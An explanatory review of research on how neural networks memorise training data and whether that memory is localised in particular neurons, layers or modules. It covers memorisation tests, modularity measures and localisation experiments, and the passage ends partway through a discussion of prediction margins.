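# Where Neural Networks Store Memorised Training Data: Modularity, Localisation and Its Consequences

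## What memorisation is and what it means to locate it in the weights

In machine learning, memorisation is a model's ability to give the right output for a training example because that example was in the training data. A language model that reproduces a page of a novel word for word has memorised the page. An image classifier that labels a particular photograph of a cat "lorry" because someone mislabelled it in the training data has memorised the label. Memorisation raises privacy and copyright problems, and it has led researchers to ask where in a network the information is stored. If a small, identifiable part of the network holds it, engineers could in principle remove that part and leave the rest unchanged, which would not be possible if the information were spread across the whole network.

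A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, which are made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) count each channel as one neuron.

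Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error in its output, called the loss. For each batch of examples, the training program measures the loss and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increased. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each example therefore affects a great many weights, which the other examples also affect. Localisation is the attempt to find the parts of the network on which the memory of a particular example depends.

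### Three ways to tell that a model has memorised something

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten definitions of memorisation for language models alone. Studies of where networks store memorised data rely mostly on three tests.

The strictest is the leave-one-out score, which Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined for classifiers. Train a model many times on the full training set and count how often it gets a particular example right. Then take that example out, train many times again, and count how often the model gets it right without having seen it. The score is the difference:

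mem(x) = P(correct on x, when x is in the training set) − P(correct on x, when x is not)

To use invented figures, an ordinary photograph of a sparrow might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the model could classify it from the other sparrows without training on it. A blurred sparrow seen from behind might score 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised if its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5. He also shows that the average score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, so a classifier with a large gap must have memorised a good deal.

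Calculating this directly takes too much computation. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated that it would require millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and used the same models to compare, for every example, those that had seen it with those that had not. *Counterfactual memorisation*, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates from earlier work, applies this comparison to language models, using a measure of accuracy on a text instead of right or wrong. It still takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is impractical for a large language model.

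Deliberately mislabelling some of the training data makes it possible to test for memorisation with a single training run. Maini and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of their training images to a wrong class chosen at random. A model that had never seen a particular mislabelled cat would call it a cat, so a model that calls it a lorry has almost certainly memorised the label. Networks can memorise a great many such labels. Feldman cites a result in which standard training reached over 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with every label random. But a mislabelled cat is an unusual thing to memorise because it contradicts all the other cats in the data, which a strange-looking cat with the right label does not. Maini and colleagues call the wrong-label test "a very strong notion of memorization" and repeated their layer-level experiments on atypical, correctly labelled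 images.

For language models, the usual test of memorisation is extraction. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable if the model reproduces it exactly after being prompted with the tokens (words or pieces of words) that precede it in the training data. The model always chooses the most likely next token. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompted the model with 32 tokens and tested it on the next 32. They scored each continuation by the fraction of tokens that were correct, and counted only a score of 1 as memorised.

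That cut-off is sensitive to small changes. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce about 10–20% of the sequences that Biderman and colleagues had listed as memorised. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and they suspect that tiny numerical differences between machines were the cause. If rounding can change whether a sequence counts as memorised, then a single changed token after zeroing some weights is weak evidence that those weights stored the sequence.

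Tests of extraction also need a control, because a capable model can complete some passages it never saw. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a model of similar size trained on the source texts completed 40%. The problem is worse with short strings. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings from Wikipedia text outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from text inside it. They therefore accept a claim of memorisation only where the model gives a training text a higher probability than it gives comparable unseen text.

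### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

Feldman argued that for many kinds of data, a model must memorise to achieve the best generalisation, meaning performance on new inputs. Machine-learning courses usually present memorisation and generalisation as opposites.

His argument starts from the distribution of the data. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species in flight or another half hidden by leaves. The mixture is long-tailed, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. A training set of n examples will contain many subpopulations exactly once, and the other examples may give little information about the right label for them. If such a singleton comes from a subpopulation that makes up roughly 1/n of all data, memorising its label helps the learner classify similar examples that will appear later. Memorising a true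 outlier, which is far rarer than that, gains almost nothing. No learner can distinguish the two cases from a single example, so a learner has to memorise the useless examples along with the rare but useful ones.

Feldman turns this into an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of an item given that it appeared exactly once in the sample. Suppose there are 50,000 samples from a Zipf distribution over 50,000 items, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time. A model that fits no singletons therefore loses about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, of accuracy, when the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

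The inequality depends on the singletons being hard to predict from the rest of the data. Feldman says that memorising a mislabelled example's label is unnecessary and can do harm when the example has plenty of correctly labelled neighbours. Many of the images that experimenters mislabel at random must be like this. A network might lose its memory of these labels without becoming less accurate, but we would learn little from that about how much accuracy it would lose if its memory of a rare bird were removed.

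Feldman and Zhang looked for the predicted effect in real image data. They reused their models to estimate influence, meaning how much the presence of one training image raises accuracy on one test image. Then they searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the network had memorised the training image (a score of at least 0.25) and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and 35 in MNIST (handwritten digits with little variety). Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images in these pairs, 1,298 were paired with only one training image. When they removed the paired CIFAR-100 training images and retrained, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%, and overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%.

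Some of this is an artefact, because nearly all the pairs with influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or shots from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts its results as support, but warns that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* goes beyond labels and describes prediction problems in which any sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples.

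Feldman and Zhang also found early evidence that most memorisation in their CIFAR-100 networks happens before the last layer. To save time, they trained one network on the whole dataset, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had been trained on every image and already represented the memorised ones similarly to others with the same label, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training made little difference.

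### Four meanings of "localised"

Ruling out a place is easier than showing that one has found the right one, partly because "localised" can stand for four different claims.

| Property | Claim about the part | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing the part destroys the memory | Set the part to zero (ablation) and check whether the memorised output disappears |
| Sufficiency | The part alone carries the memory | Copy the part into a comparable model that never saw the example and check whether the output appears |
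| Specificity | The part serves little else | Set the part to zero and measure performance on everything else |
| Completeness | No other route to the memory remains | After the removal, try other prompts, altered inputs and further training |

In an invented example, a network with 1,000 neurons has memorised the label "lorry" for one photograph of a cat. An experimenter zeroes 5 neurons and the prediction flips to "cat". (Maini and colleagues report similar counts for real image classifiers.) The flip shows that those 5 neurons are necessary for the "lorry" prediction on this photograph when the other 995 are left unchanged.

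Zeroing a few neurons can change a prediction even when most of the memory is stored elsewhere, so the change does not show that those neurons are sufficient to produce the memorised answer. Suppose that 200 neurons each add 0.01 to the network's score for "lorry", and that "lorry" leads "cat" by 0.04. Zeroing any 5 of them removes 0.05 and flips the prediction, although the other 195 still hold their share of the memory.

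Whether the damage is specific also remains unknown until the experimenter tests the damaged network on other images. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* that when a method selects the weights most important to the data it is meant to remove, those weights may also support data that should stay. The damage tends to affect the images most similar to the removed ones, and an average over the whole dataset can hide it.

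Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish because it covers every input, including those nobody has tried. The invented network might still answer "lorry" to a cropped copy of the photograph. It is well documented that whether a language model reproduces memorised text depends on the input. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450, on a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that placing retrieved documents in the prompt suppressed some memorised passages and brought out others that the test without those documents had missed. Cooper and colleagues could support claims of memorisation even for book passages to which Llama 3.1 70B gave probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁷, far too low for anyone to obtain the passages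 by sampling. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the general rule that successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but failed extraction does not show that the memory is absent.

### Editing, unlearning and the four views

Two practical uses depend on these distinctions. One is editing, which means changing a trained model's answer to a chosen question, such as who runs a company, without changing its other behaviour. Specificity matters most for editing.

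Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. The data to remove is the forget set, and the data whose effect should stay is the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, which may still do well on the forget set. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues retrained an image classifier without 5,000 of its 40,000 training images, and it still classified 86.3% of the missing images correctly, about the same as its 85.9% on test images. An unlearning method that reduced accuracy on the missing images to zero would therefore have removed too much. Localised unlearning changes only a chosen subset of the weights, though the subset can be large; theirs was 30% of the network. Unlearning must also be complete. If the data returns under a different prompt or after a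 little more training, it was still in the model.

Researchers hold four main views about where memorised data is stored. Maini and colleagues concluded that each memorised example depends on a few neurons, dispersed over several layers. Others look for memorised data in directions in weight space, which are fixed patterns of change across many weights at once. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) traces some of these directions to particular early and late layers. A third group thinks the data is spread across the network and mixed with everything else, so no small part can be removed without affecting the rest. Still others hold that the location is not fixed, because the training procedure can determine where the data is stored.

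## Modularity in trained networks and how it is measured

Whether memorised data can be stored in a small part of a network depends partly on whether trained networks have distinct parts. Researchers call a network modular if it divides into such parts, called modules, but *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) found no universally agreed definition of the term. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. It is functionally modular if its parts each do a separate job. Researchers can measure structural modularity from the weights alone, but they have to run the network to learn what its parts do.

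### Splitting a network into clusters

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues measured structural modularity in image classifiers. Their method first appeared in an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020).

The method first turns the network into a graph. Each neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs, becomes a node, and an edge joins each pair of connected neurons. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so positive and negative connections of equal strength count the same. In convolutional networks, the nodes are channels. The calculation uses no training data.

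An algorithm then divides the points into k groups, X₁ to X_k. The score for a division is its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here X̄ᵢ is everything outside group i, and W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of the edges that leave the group. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the edge weights at every neuron in the group, so edges inside the group count twice. Suppose a network has two groups, each with volume 100, and the edges between them have a total weight of 10. The n-cut is 10/100 + 10/100 = 0.2. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it, here 10%. Putting a single weakly connected neuron in its own group does not give a good score, because all of its edges leave the group and the group's ratio is 1.

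Finding the division with the lowest possible n-cut takes too much computation, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of edge weights, and let D be a matrix with each neuron's total edge weight on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm finds the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each of these k eigenvectors contains one number per neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to have similar numbers. Together, the eigenvectors give each neuron k coordinates, and the standard k-means algorithm groups the neurons that lie close together.

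A low n-cut can also come from the distribution of weight values. A network with a few large weights and many zeros may split easily regardless of what it has learned. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights at random within each layer, then clustered the shuffled network and measured its n-cut. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each layer but changes which neurons they connect.

The 2020 experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers trained half the networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. After training, they pruned each network by setting weights to zero in stages until 90% were zero. They then divided each pruned network into 4 clusters and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. The last two columns of the table show the mean n-cuts divided by 4.

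| Training data | Dropout | Networks, out of 10, with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffled copies | Connection weight leaving a cluster | The same in shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | No | 7 | 50% | 51% |
| MNIST (digits) | Yes | 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 10 | 47% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Yes | 10 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | No | 1 | 52% | 50% |
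| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Yes | 9 | 46% | 50% |

Pruned networks were often more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, though five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less clusterable than all of theirs. The differences are small. Even in the most modular group, over 40% of a cluster's connection weight led out of it, compared with roughly 58–61% in untrained networks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

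The later version also tested larger networks, dividing each into 12 clusters. Six well-known ImageNet classifiers each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but some margins were again tiny. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, compared with an average of 4.185 for its shuffled copies. Pruned small convolutional networks were no more clustered than their shuffled copies.

In one of these experiments, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised the whole set, and after pruning each had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies. The effect was about as large as for real images. With 60,000 random images, the networks learned nothing, and none had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. Clusters therefore form even when a network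 can only memorise, but the researchers did not check whether particular clusters held particular images.

The researchers tested whether different regions of a network handle different kinds of input by training networks on a mixture of handwritten digits and pictures of vertical lines. If regions specialised in this way, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either kind of image alone. Instead, their n-cuts fell between those of the networks trained on digits and those trained on lines, although the researchers warn that the line pictures are artificial.

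Researchers test whether a cluster matters to the network by disabling neurons in it. In the 2020 experiments, on a clothing classifier with 10 clusters, they disabled the part of a cluster that lay in one layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling each of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. Some parts were clearly important, but many were very small or made little difference. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) ran automated tests of this kind on a range of networks and found evidence that the clusters capture some specialisation.

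A high modularity score may not mean that a network stores memories separately. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped neurons by how similarly they behave in 249 small digit classifiers. Dropout raised the modularity score sharply, mainly because it turned neurons in the same group into near-copies of each other. If the near-copies carry the same memory, zeroing one may leave that memory intact. The choice of similarity measure also affects which modules a researcher finds. In the same study, groups of neurons that respond to similar inputs were quite different from groups that have similar effects on the output.

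### Finding the weights that do a particular job

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) chose a sub-task first and then searched for the weights that perform it. They trained a network on the whole task, froze its weights, and then learned a mask for the sub-task. The mask is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and removes the others.

The choice to keep a weight (one) or remove it (zero) has no gradient, so ordinary training cannot learn it directly. Csordás and colleagues gave each weight a score lᵢ and converted it into a probability of keeping the weight. During training they drew masks at random from these probabilities, measured the error on the sub-task, and adjusted the scores as if the choice were continuous. They also added a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which lowers the score of any weight the sub-task does not need. After training, they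 kept the weights with a probability above one half.

They used the masks to check whether a network specialises, which means using different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses weights, which means performing a function with the same weights wherever that function is needed.

To test specialisation, they trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. With only the weights in the addition mask, a feedforward network got 100% of additions right and no multiplications. When they removed those weights, accuracy fell to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. There were 3.8 times as many multiplication weights, and removing them cut addition accuracy to 20%. The network had specialised, but many weights served both operations.

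Csordás and colleagues trained another network to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, from different inputs. They found that it had in effect learned addition twice, with little reuse of weights between the sums. When they removed the weights for one sum, its accuracy fell to about 20%, while accuracy on the other stayed above 90%.

A further check on this network showed that a mask can miss other copies of the same function. The researchers removed the weights for one sum from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers intact, and the network still got around 90% of both sums right. They suggest that the network contained several sub-networks that could each compute that sum, and that the mask had found only one of them.

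Csordás and colleagues also looked for weights that individual classes depend on. They took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and learned a mask on nine of them, so the mask should leave out weights that only the tenth class needed. They kept the final layer's connections to the tenth class so that the network could still predict it. Accuracy on that class fell by 40–60% in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100% in the much deeper ResNet-110, with little loss on the other classes. When aeroplanes were the excluded class, the network tended to misclassify them as birds or ships, probably because images of all three often have a blue background.

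This is good evidence of specificity, since the damage fell mainly on one class. But it may overstate how much of the network is specific to that class, because training the mask on data without aeroplanes also favours removing weights that push other images towards "aeroplane", even if the network also uses those weights for other classes.

Some weights had an even narrower use. SCAN is a dataset of short commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into actions. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on every kind of command, then learned masks on a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words, and one mask removed almost half the final-layer weights for the jump action. The researchers concluded that the network had separate weights for particular combinations and had not learned a general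 rule. Weights specific to a combination are closer to memorisation than weights specific to a class, although many training examples share each combination.

### How much separation a separate function needs

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether structural modules become functional ones. They built a network from two halves of 100 neurons, each densely connected internally, and varied the fraction p of possible connections between the halves. Each half received one handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves therefore needed to exchange only one bit, and each could specialise in recognising its own digit.

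They measured structural modularity with a standard score, Q, which compares the connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. For this design it comes to

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection between the halves exists and approaches 0.5 when none do. Béna and Goodman measured functional specialisation using weight masks, a retrained output layer, and the correlation between each half's activity and each digit. On the retraining and correlation measures, the halves began to specialise only when Q passed 0.49, which means that fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them remained. On the mask measure, specialisation began to rise at a lower Q, but did not rise substantially until Q was about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35, which looks strongly modular, could have almost no functional specialisation.

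When Q is 0.49, only about 1% of the connections in Béna and Goodman's network cross between its halves. The clusters that Filan and colleagues found in pruned image classifiers were much less separate, with over 40% of the connection weight leaving the average cluster. This comparison is rough because the networks and measures differ. Béna and Goodman also note that their task needed very little communication, which may be why specialisation appeared only when the halves were almost completely separate. Still, clusters in the weights are weak evidence of separate functions unless someone also tests what each cluster does.

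### Why modules might arise

The two main explanations of why networks become modular come from research on evolution. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) argue that when each connection lowers fitness, selection favours networks that drop the links between parts with little need to communicate. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) attribute modules to changing goals that combine the same sub-problems in different ways. A network with a separate part for each sub-problem can then adapt by changing only the links between parts.

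Evidence from trained networks gives mixed support to the idea that pressure to save connections produces modularity. Filan and colleagues used pruning because it resembles this pressure, and it lowered n-cuts in fully connected networks. But they also trained digit classifiers with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total absolute size of a network's weights. Before pruning, these classifiers had an average n-cut of 9.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 6.50. The penalty produced weights that would cluster easily if arranged at random, but training arranged them in a less modular way.

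Ordinary training on a fixed dataset does not test Kashtan and Alon's explanation, because the goal never changes. There is some evidence that sub-problems matter even when the goal stays the same. Filan and colleagues trained networks to add two digits shown side by side, so that a separate group of neurons could read each digit. After pruning, all five networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name the digit, three of five did.

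Modules can also come from the starting weights. Filan and colleagues assigned neurons to random groups before training, then strengthened the weights within groups and weakened those between them. The resulting digit classifiers were as accurate as ordinary networks. After pruning, about 48% of the average cluster's connection weight went to neurons in other clusters, compared with 74% in ordinary networks. The method was much less effective in convolutional networks. Some researchers now train networks to be modular, hoping to make them easier to explain.

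### Modules in language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for functional modules in models far larger than these classifiers. The researchers traced the neurons involved in 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Tasks depended on overlapping neurons in the models if they use the same brain network in humans, and on distinct neurons otherwise. Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems.

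Training may not be the only cause of this pattern. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) tracked the neurons for different tasks through the earliest steps of training and found that they overlapped in a structured way before training began. At step 0, the overlap between the most strongly overlapping pair of tasks was about 3.6 times the background level. The cause is unknown, but the result means that studies of how modules emerge need an untrained network as a control.

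The number of modules also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided neurons into 10, 15 or 20 modules and used language models to summarise the texts that activated each one. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every setting, but the single programming module at 10 became several at 20, including one for analysing and debugging code. Other neurons do not fit such a division. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set that stay highly active across many different tasks.

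The work closest to memorised text is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons without deciding in advance what they should do. It found thousands of groups, including some for fixed phrases and for copying. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer, but on only 10.3% of held-out prompts. Passing both tests is stronger evidence than clustering gives. However, a fixed phrase may occur in many documents, so the neurons that support it need not store any particular one.

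Mixture-of-experts models are divided by design into many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts need not correspond to subjects, and *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes it as unclear whether such specialisation emerges in pretrained models that handle both images and text. *EMO* (2026) encouraged it by making all the tokens in a document share one pool of experts during training. The resulting groups of experts matched subject areas, so the training procedure largely determined where the model processed each subject. The full model performed as well as standard mixture-of-experts models, and a small subset of its experts remained effective when used alone.

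### From a class to a single training example

Research on modularity makes it plausible that a small part of a network could hold memorised data. Networks form clusters while memorising random labels, and some weights matter to one class but little to the others. But finding a module for a class or a task does not show that a network has one for a single training example. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of aeroplanes, and the weights that Csordás and colleagues linked to the class may detect wings and blue sky, which also help the network recognise aeroplanes it has never seen. Their experiment cannot distinguish these weights from any that store one unusual aeroplane.

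Applying the same method to single examples would be difficult. A mask for one image only has to produce one correct answer, and a great many subsets of the weights could do that, including ones that don't store the image. Béna and Goodman note that masks can find accurate sub-networks even in networks with random, untrained weights, so they had to check that masks on their trained networks performed substantially better. A search for the weights behind one memorised label would need a similar control, such as a network trained without that example.

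In the random-label experiment, the number of neurons also limited how separately the labels could be stored. The networks memorised 3,000 labels with 1,024 hidden neurons, too few for each label to have its own. Even if each label depended on only one hidden neuron, the average neuron would have helped store about three labels. A memorised example might still depend on only a few neurons, but in a network like this many of those neurons would have to help store other examples.

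## The case that memorised examples depend on a few neurons

Before researchers looked for individual neurons, many believed that networks memorise in their last few layers. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) supported this belief by measuring how many layers an image passes through before its activations reveal the network's final prediction. After each layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar activations and took the most common class among them. An image's prediction depth is the first layer at which this class matches the network's output and continues to match it at every later layer. Mislabelled and confusing images had higher prediction depths than typical ones.

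Baldock and colleagues also trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 40% of the training images. In the earlier layers, the network's representations of the mislabelled images resembled those of other images from their original classes. They matched the wrong labels only in the later layers. During training, the network also assigned these images to their original classes first and learned the wrong labels afterwards.

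Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes in each layer's activations. After a VGG-16 network had memorised random labels, its early layers still grouped the images by their true classes. Grouping by random label appeared abruptly in the later layers. The researchers then rewound the last convolutional layer, replacing its weights with those from an earlier epoch (one pass through the training data), and left every other layer unchanged. On new images, the rewound network was more than 90% as accurate as the original network had been at its best before memorisation set in.

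Both studies show where the wrong label becomes visible in the activations, but the network may need earlier layers to produce it. Suppose an early layer detects an odd patch of background in one photograph of a cat, and a late layer maps that patch to the label "lorry". The label would be visible only in the late layer, although the memory depends on both layers. An earlier experiment by Feldman and Zhang, who retrained only the last layer, suggested that most memorisation happens before that layer.

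### Testing the layers

Maini and colleagues tested the belief about the last layers with three experiments. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The training images came from CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 10% of the labels wrong.

Their first experiment, gradient accounting, compared how strongly clean and mislabelled images affected each layer during training. They computed one gradient per layer from the clean images and another from the mislabelled ones, then divided each gradient's length by the square root of the layer's number of weights so that layers of different sizes could be compared. No layer received a much larger gradient from the mislabelled images than from the clean ones. Across the layers, the mislabelled images contributed about as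 much as the clean images, even though there were nine times as many clean images. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below −0.75 for most of the period in which the network memorised the wrong labels.

Maini and colleagues concluded that mislabelled images influence every layer and that learning them works against learning the clean images. However, this is little evidence of where the network stores the labels. The combined gradient was much smaller than the gradient from either the mislabelled or the clean images, which means that the two had similar lengths and roughly opposite directions. That could also happen in a layer that the network does not need for memorisation.

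Layer rewinding is a more direct test. Maini and colleagues rewound one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch, as Stephenson and colleagues had done, but measured whether the network still gave the mislabelled training images their wrong labels. The network reproduced fewer than 20% of these labels until epoch 30 of 50. Yet rewinding the final layers of the finished network to before epoch 30 had little effect on how many it reproduced. Some other layers mattered, but their depth differed between the three architectures, and they were similar to the layers that mattered for clean images.

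This does not directly contradict the earlier rewinding result, because Stephenson and colleagues used a different network and dataset and measured accuracy on new images, which can recover even if the network still remembers many wrong labels. Both results are also compatible with Maini and colleagues' suggestion that the important layers depend on the network and the task.

Another problem with rewinding is that layers learn at different speeds, so rewinding a layer may have little effect because the layer had finished changing early in training. Maini and colleagues therefore reset one layer to its untrained starting weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean images alone, without the mislabelled ones. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The other layers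 must therefore have contained enough information to produce those labels.

The test can show that a layer was unnecessary for memorisation, but not that it was necessary. If the wrong labels do not return, the layer may have been necessary, or retraining may have found different weights that suit the clean images. In one MNIST network, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% while the fifth layer was retraining, then ended below 10%. Evidently, some settings of that layer learned from clean images alone let the network produce most of the wrong labels.

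Retraining one layer at a time also cannot rule out that several late layers store the memories together. If the last three layers each held a copy of the same information, resetting any one of them would leave two copies, and each layer would look unnecessary. The experiment is good evidence against storage in one particular layer, but weaker evidence against storage in the last few.

Maini and colleagues repeated the three experiments on correctly labelled but atypical images, which a network usually gets wrong unless it has trained on them. The results were similar. The network reached 100% accuracy on the atypical images whichever layer they retrained on typical ones.

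### Removing neurons until the prediction changes

Since no single layer seemed to hold the memories, Maini and colleagues searched the whole network for the neurons behind each prediction. They took one training image x with training label y and looked for the neuron whose removal would do the most harm to that prediction and the least to others. At each step, they chose neuron j in layer l by

(l\*, j\*) = argmax over l, j of [∇ ( ℓ(F̄(x), y) − (1/n) L(S, F̄) )]ₗ,ⱼ

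The first term, ℓ(F̄(x), y), is the loss on the chosen image. The second is the average loss on the training set, estimated from a random batch. The gradient, ∇, estimates how a change at each neuron would affect the difference between the two, and "argmax" means the neuron with the highest value. F̄ is the network's average output for five copies of the image with random noise added. Tiny, carefully chosen changes can often flip a classifier's prediction, so without the noise the search might find such a weakness instead of the neurons that normally support the prediction.

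After choosing a neuron, they set its activation to zero and repeated the search on the modified network until the prediction changed. This greedy search takes the best neuron at each step without checking whether a different combination would work better. They applied it to 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images in ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and averaged the number of neurons zeroed for each image over more than 30 training runs.

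Flipping the prediction took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. The neurons were in several layers, mostly the same ones for both kinds of image. The low counts for mislabelled images are the basis for the view that each memory depends on a few neurons.

The counts also helped find labelling errors. Between a randomly chosen mislabelled image and a randomly chosen clean one, the mislabelled image had the lower count about 89% of the time. Existing methods based on how quickly a network learns or forgets an image scored 87% and 93%.

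A few neurons can still have many weights, because each neuron in these experiments is a whole channel. A channel that applies a 3 × 3 filter to 128 input channels has 1,152 weights, so five of them have nearly 6,000. As in the random-label experiment, there are also too few neurons for each label to have its own. With 5,000 mislabelled images (10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000), five critical neurons per image and, say, 2,000 channels, the average channel would be among the critical neurons for about 13 of them.

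### Is the memory compact or the prediction weak?

A low count of removed neurons may mean only that the prediction was easy to change. A prediction changes once the removals have reduced its margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, to zero.

Suppose that removing any neuron from a suitable list reduces an image's margin by 0.4. The prediction for a mislabelled image with a margin of 2 would flip after 5 removals, and the prediction for a clean image with a margin of 6 would flip after 15. These invented figures almost exactly match Maini and colleagues' result, even though the information behind both predictions is equally spread out. The mislabelled image needs fewer removals because it started closer to the decision boundary.

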